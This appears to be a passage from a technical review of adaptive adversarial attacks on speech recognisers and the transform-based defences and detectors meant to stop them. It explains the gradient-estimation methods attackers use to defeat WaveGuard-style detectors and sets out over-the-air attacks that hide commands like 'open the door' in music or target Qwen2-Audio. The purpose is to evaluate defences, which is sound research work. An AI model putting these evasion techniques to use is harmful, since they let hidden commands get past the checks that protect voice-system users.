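The attacker's program needs the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a tiny change in each sample. Resampling and fixed filtering make this easy because both are linear. One can write them as multiplication by a matrix $A$, and then

$$\nabla_x L(Ax)=A^{\top}\,\nabla_u L(u)\Big|_{u=Ax}$$

For an ordinary filter, $A^{\top}$ is the same filter run backwards in time. It therefore removes the same frequencies from the gradient that the defence removes from the audio, so the program puts the perturbation in the frequencies that the filter lets through.

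Rounding the samples is different. Its output moves in steps, so a tiny change to the input usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. The standard tool here is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The program runs the real transform forwards to get the transcript and the loss, but uses a smooth substitute when it works backwards. The crudest substitute, called the straight-through estimator, assumes that the transform changes nothing:

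$$\nabla_x L(T(x))\approx\nabla_u L(u)\Big|_{u=T(x)}$$

Random transforms need another tool, expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step, the program draws $K$ random versions of the transform and averages their gradients:

$$g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_d\,L\bigl(T_k(x+d),\,t\bigr)$$

Averaging the gradient over 16 independent draws cuts its random part to about a quarter, so the program follows the part that the draws share.

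| Transform | Gradient | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Exact, with a differentiable version of the program | Only if the rate is random |
| Band-pass filtering | Exact | Only if the cut-offs are random |
| Noise injection | Exact, because adding noise leaves the gradient unchanged | Always |
| Pitch shifting | Exact but jumpy, or approximate | Only if the shift is random |

The first three rows agree with the classification in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, whose 22 transforms do not include pitch shifting. The last row follows from how a phase vocoder works, since its phase calculation jumps whenever an angle passes $\pi$, which can make the gradient erratic. The straight-through estimator would do badly here. If the defence shifts pitch up two semitones and the recogniser is sensitive at 1,122 Hz, the attacker has to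 add sound at 1,000 Hz, but the estimator would add it at 1,122 Hz. Shifting the gradient down two semitones should be a better approximation.

### WaveGuard's own adaptive test

To avoid WaveGuard's alarm, an attacker has to get the target text $t$ into the transcripts of both the recording and its transformed copy. Hussain and colleagues therefore minimised the sum of two losses:

$$\min_d\ L(x+d,\,t)+L(T(x+d),\,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_i|d_i|\le\varepsilon$$

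They attacked DeepSpeech on the same 100 recordings as before, for 5,000 steps each. The cap $\varepsilon$ started at 500 on the 16-bit scale and shrank by a fifth each time both transcripts matched the target. The straight-through estimator was good enough for filtering and rounding, but it led to loud perturbations for resampling, so they wrote a differentiable version of the resampling step.

The table gives the mean maximum amplitude of the perturbations, their peak level relative to the speech, the share of recordings whose transcript matched the target exactly, and the detector's area under the curve (AUC).

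| Transform | Amplitude | Level | Target in original | Target in copy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | −45.3 dB | 100% | – | – |
| Shelf filters | 92 | −44.1 dB | 91% | 72% | 0.45 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 215 | −36.7 dB | 100% | 81% | 0.11 |
| Resampling through 6,000 Hz | 342 | −32.7 dB | 100% | 78% | 0.31 |

Filtering and resampling both had an AUC of 1.00 against unaware versions of this attack, but fell below 0.5, worse than guessing, against the aware attacker. This happened because the aware attacker's recordings gave more consistent transcripts than benign ones. Flagging suspiciously consistent transcripts would not help for long, because the attacker could allow a wrong letter or two in the copy's transcript.

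Filtering forced the attacker to make the perturbation only about 1 dB louder. Resampling worked better, requiring more than four times the amplitude needed without a defence, but the perturbation was still slightly quieter than the average one Carlini and Wagner needed against undefended DeepSpeech.

Even 342 is probably more than an attacker needs to get past resampling. The cap on the noise shrank only when both transcripts were perfect, but the resampling alarm goes off only when the character error rate between them exceeds 0.48. An attacker who just wants to avoid the alarm could let nearly half the letters in the copy's transcript be wrong, and could presumably use less noise. The differentiable version of resampling also used simple interpolation for the gradient, which may not match the real resampler exactly.

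The mean of 92 for filtering may instead be too low. If the 28 failed perturbations had never succeeded, they would have stayed near the cap of 500 and raised the mean to at least about 140. Most of them therefore probably succeeded during the search but failed the final check, so the attacker would need slightly more than 92 to succeed reliably.

### Rebuilding speech from a summary

Two other WaveGuard transforms held out much longer. One reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram with 80 bands, discards the phase and then estimates a waveform that fits the spectrogram. The other uses linear prediction, an old method of speech coding that describes each sample as a weighted sum of the samples before it:

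$$x(n)=\sum_{k=1}^{20}a_k\,x(n-k)+e(n)$$

For each 25-millisecond window, the program keeps the 20 weights, which roughly describe the shape of the vocal tract, and replaces the remainder $e(n)$ with random noise. A perturbation can therefore affect the output only by changing the weights.

| Transform | Starting cap | Amplitude | Level | Target in copy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0% | 0.97 |
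| Linear prediction | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0% | 0.94 |
| Mel spectrogram | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0% | 0.92 |
| Linear prediction | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0% | 0.77 |
| Mel spectrogram | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 31% | 0.48 |
| Linear prediction | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 73% | 0.21 |

Both detectors failed only when the perturbation's peak reached about a sixth of the speech's peak, a level that is plainly audible. The mel detector did worse than chance even though only 31% of the copies produced the exact target, because near misses also keep the two transcripts similar.

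Hussain and colleagues recommend the mel version for systems with ordinary users because, at very low false-alarm rates, it caught the most attacks from attackers who knew about the defence. It takes about 0.57 seconds per recording on their processor, nearly four times as long as resampling but much less time than transcription.

### When a failed calculation looks like a strong defence

Linear prediction would have looked much stronger if Hussain and colleagues had attacked it only with the straight-through estimator. The detector caught every one of those attacks, even when they raised the cap on the perturbation to 16,000, at which the perturbation peaked above the speech itself. They then attacked using a differentiable version of linear prediction, which broke the detector at 2,167.

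Making the attack louder did not help the attacker, which was a warning sign. An attacker allowed to drown out the speech should always find something that works, so a defence that survives at that level has probably made the gradient estimate unreliable without ruling out a successful attack. The mel result calls for some of the same caution, because estimating the phase takes many repeated calculations, and a better gradient through them might lead to a quieter attack.

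The most informative recent test is of audio compression. Prescott and colleagues used the straight-through estimator to attack Whisper base through several formats, averaging over eight slightly noisy copies at each step. The table compares the resulting word error rates (WERs) with those from an ordinary attack on Whisper without compression.

| Largest change to a sample | No compression | MP3 | Opus | EnCodec |
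|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 76.8% | 59.2% | 21.9% | 7.1% |
| 0.01 | 82.1% | 104.7% | 32.6% | 11.2% |
| 0.02 | 95.5% | 107.5% | 55.1% | 24.7% |

At caps of 0.01 and above, MP3 gave no protection. EnCodec, a neural codec, seems to protect very well, but Prescott and colleagues found that the attack had made little progress on its objective. In a preliminary test on 50 recordings, changing the number of steps or noisy copies made no real difference. Their other attack, which blends codebook entries, made far more progress.

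They do not present the stronger attack as the worst case either, because they sharpened the blend on the same schedule for every codec.

### Does speech differ from images?

Researchers have broken most defences of this kind for image classifiers, but Hussain and colleagues argue that this result only partly applies to speech. An image attack has to produce one wrong label for the picture and its transformed copy, while a targeted speech attack has to produce the attacker's chosen symbol at every time step in both the recording and its transformed copy. In a recurrent network, each output also depends on other frames. They conclude that an attacker who knows the defence has to add a significant amount of noise to defeat even simple transforms.

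Their results for resampling fit this argument, but those for filtering don't, since the increase from 81 to 92 is slight. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that small, inaudible perturbations easily bypass the simple transforms. The argument also applies only to targeted attacks.

In the image field, perturbations computed for an undefended model often work on a defended one if they are strong enough. Hussain and colleagues also scaled up perturbations computed for undefended DeepSpeech to an amplitude of 8,000, but the mel and linear prediction detectors still labelled at least 97% of recordings correctly. This result differs from the image results, but its scope is narrow. They did not repeat the test for resampling or filtering, and scaling up a quiet perturbation is a poor substitute for computing a loud one.

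Speech may well be harder to attack through a transform than images, at least when the attacker wants a particular sentence transcribed. For transforms that need little computation, the extra difficulty is 1 to 13 dB.

### How much averaging adds

Olivier and Raj measured what an attacker gains by averaging gradients over random noise. They defended DeepSpeech2 by training it on noisy speech and taking a vote over its transcripts of 16 copies of the input, with noise at $s=0.02$. They ran an untargeted attack on 100 recordings, once with an ordinary gradient and once with the average of 16 gradients.

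| SNR of the perturbation | WER, one draw per step | WER, 16 draws per step |
|---|---|---|
| 35 dB | 29% | 34% |
| 30 dB | 39% | 46% |
| 25 dB | 54% | 60% |
| 20 dB | 66% | 70% or 77% |
| 15 dB | 90% | 100% |
| 10 dB | 100% | 100% |

(Two tables in the paper disagree about the result at 20 dB.)

Averaging made the attack stronger at every level below saturation, but usually by only five to ten points. One reason may be that the ordinary attack also runs with fresh noise at each of its 50 steps, so it does some averaging over the whole run. The gain could be larger for a targeted attack, which has to control many frames at once, but the experiments did not include that comparison.

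The small gap counts in favour of noise injection. The targeted attack still had to become much louder even when it took the defence into account, whereas averaging should have broken a defence that worked mainly by confusing the gradient. Olivier and Raj call the earlier tests of noise by Żelasko and colleagues incomplete because those tests did not adapt the attack.

### Attacks built to survive playback

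Some attackers prepare for transforms without thinking about a defence, because a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone also filter the sound and add noise. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, put all of this into the calculation:

$$\min_d\ \mathbb{E}_{h,w}\bigl[L\bigl(h*(x+B(d))+w,\ t\bigr)+c\,\|d\|\bigr]$$

$B$ is a band-pass filter that limits the perturbation to 1,000–4,000 Hz. The symbol $*$ stands for convolution, $h$ is a room echo drawn from 615 recorded examples, and $w$ is newly drawn Gaussian noise.

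The researchers hid "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google" in four seconds of a Bach cello suite and of a pop song. DeepSpeech transcribed the target phrase in all ten trials for each of the six combinations, both from a loudspeaker half a metre away and over FM radio. The SNR ranged from 13.4 dB for "open the door" in the song to 0.2 dB for "ok google" in the cello suite. However, for each combination the researchers played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and kept the version with the quietest perturbation that never failed. A fresh set of trials might have included some failures.

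They also left out parts of the calculation for the easiest phrase, "hello world". No single part was enough for a working attack. The filter and the noise together produced one, but the perturbation had to be louder than the music, at SNRs of about −4 dB. Adding the room echoes raised the SNR to 9.3 dB for Bach and 11.8 dB for the song. Knowing the right kind of distortion thus let the attacker make the perturbation 13 to 16 dB quieter relative to the music.

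A clean resampling through 8,000 Hz keeps almost everything below 4,000 Hz, and a filter from 300 to 5,000 Hz keeps the whole band that Yakura and Sakuma used. Neither would remove much of their perturbation, which also resists added noise to some extent. Either transform would still alter the music, so it might disrupt the attack in another way.

Preparing an attack for one kind of distortion does not prepare it for all of them. WaveGuard's resampling and filtering detectors caught every recording of an attack that Qin and colleagues had built to survive echo. However, that attack was already unreliable, producing its exact target for only 47% of the recordings in the WaveGuard test.

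Dörr, Markert and colleagues, in *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, dealt with a smaller distortion, a shift of a few milliseconds. They put up to 800 samples of silence in front of recordings made by Carlini and Wagner's method, and the transcript drifted up to 30 characters away from the target. It returned to the target at 320 and 640 samples, where DeepSpeech's frames line up again. They then recomputed the attack with a random amount of silence at each step. After $N$ steps, the program can expect to have met

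$$320\left(1-\left(\frac{319}{320}\right)^{N}\right)$$

different offsets, or 306 of the 320 after 1,000 steps. Three of their four new recordings gave the exact target at every offset, and the fourth was at most one character off.

An attacker can easily defeat a defence based on random silence, and the same approach may work against a random pitch shift. When played through the air, the new recordings came closer to the target than the old ones but still failed. For one 29-character target, the average distance fell from 28.0 to 17.6 characters. Much of the failure was due to DeepSpeech, which also transcribed unmodified recordings badly in the same room.

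Sadasivan and colleagues tested separately the ingredients of the "Hey Qwen" noise that they had played to Qwen2-Audio through the air.

| Random changes in the calculation | Success through the air |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Time shifts | 0% |
| Time shifts and added noise | 0% |
| Time shifts and missing frequency bands | 70% |
| Time shifts, added noise and missing frequency bands | 100% |

Removing random frequency bands caused the difference. A band-pass filter also removes part of the spectrum, so this attacker is partly prepared for that defence. The gap between 70% and 100% is less certain because it comes from only three of ten text generations.

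The researchers tested sampling-rate changes, noise reduction and EnCodec against noise that did not account for any of these defences, and they warn that an attacker who knows about the defences could adapt.

### Recent tests, and what they call adaptive

Zhang and colleagues describe their test of resampling, pitch shifting and filtering on VibeVoice-ASR as one of adaptive defence. In this test, the defender adapts by processing the audio after the attacker has finished. The attacker never optimises through any of the three transforms, so the WERs of 56% to 71% are for an attack that does not account for them. An attack that took resampling into account would probably do more damage.

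The same applies to ROSETok, the retrained speech encoder that the paper proposes as a defence. A language model using ROSETok scored 92.7 at understanding spoken commands without an attack and 77.9 under attack. But that version of ROSETok had been trained on 2,000 examples of the same attack, computed on other encoders. An attack computed on ROSETok itself could lower the score much further.

*IO-RAE* (2026) presents a reversible perturbation that stops speech recognisers from correctly transcribing private speech. In the targeted version, tested on Common Voice, the recogniser still output the chosen text in 26% of cases after a low-pass filter, 45% after added noise and 59% after rounding. The untargeted version succeeded at least 98.5% of the time under every treatment. However, its word error rates were only 17% to 29%, so the measure apparently counts a transcript with a few wrong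 words as a success.

None of these papers tests resampling, band-pass filtering or pitch shifting on a current recogniser against an attacker who knows the exact settings. The best evidence on resampling and band-pass filtering still comes from the older recognisers DeepSpeech and Kaldi. In *DOMPTEUR*, the attacker hardly had to add louder noise to fool models retrained with band-pass filtering. A defender who relies on one of these transforms today would have to test it against such an attacker themselves.

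### What a known transform is still worth

A transform can force an attacker who knows about it to use a louder perturbation. In these tests, the increase was about 1 dB for filtering, less than 13 dB for resampling, 13 to 19 dB for noise injection with noise training, and about 30 dB for rebuilding speech from a mel spectrogram. The tests used different measures and recognisers, so small differences between these figures mean little.

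A louder perturbation protects the system only if somebody hears it and becomes suspicious. Yakura and Sakuma played each of their six recordings to 25 people. Between 32% and 56% noticed something abnormal, and their comments mentioned fuzzy music, birds or a bad phone connection. Nobody heard the hidden phrase. Even with a list of eight phrases to choose from, at most 8% picked the right one. If a server transcribes files that nobody listens to, the extra loudness gives no protection unless the system checks for noise.

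A transform also makes the attack take more computation. An attacker facing WaveGuard has to run the recogniser twice per step, and averaging over 16 draws takes 16 runs. Sadasivan and colleagues used batches of 20 over 5,000 steps, or about 100,000 runs for one four-second sound. That much computation would stop an attacker who has to alter live speech, but not one who prepares a sound once and plays it for months.

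These defences are more dependable against attackers who reuse perturbations from elsewhere or cannot compute new ones. Keeping the recogniser secret helps less than it might seem, because an attacker can put the same transform in front of a public model and compute a transfer attack through both. Randomness may be more useful against attackers who can only submit recordings and observe the output. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, most transforms failed against attackers who knew about them, but most random transforms withstood such attackers when they had only this limited access. These results are for speaker recognition, and results for speech recognition may differ.

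### Judging a published defence

The table lists questions to ask before trusting a claim that a defence withstands aware attackers.

| Question | Reason to ask |
|---|---|
| Did the attack optimise through the transform, with its real settings? | "Adaptive" may describe only the defender's processing |
| Did the researchers try more than one gradient estimate? | The straight-through estimator made linear prediction look unbreakable |
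| Does success approach 100% as the perturbation gets very loud? | If not, the attack is probably faulty |
| Is the aware attack at least as strong as the unaware one? | The reverse points to a failed search |
| Did extra steps and other step sizes stop helping? | The search may have ended too early |
| For a random transform, how many draws did each step average? | One draw can understate the damage |
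| How loud was the perturbation, with and without the defence? | A success rate has no meaning without a level |
| Does the average loudness include the failed attacks? | A few easy or difficult recordings can distort it |
| Did the test include untargeted attacks? | Blocking a chosen sentence does not protect the speaker's words |
| What are the errors and false alarms on benign speech at the same setting? | A harsher setting can buy robustness by ruining transcripts |

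WaveGuard's test does well on most of these criteria. It reports the perturbation's loudness, compares gradient estimates and raises the limit on the perturbation until each detector fails. It leaves out untargeted attackers who know the detector. Their task can't be harder than the targeted one it tests, since they can choose whichever wrong transcription is easiest to produce.
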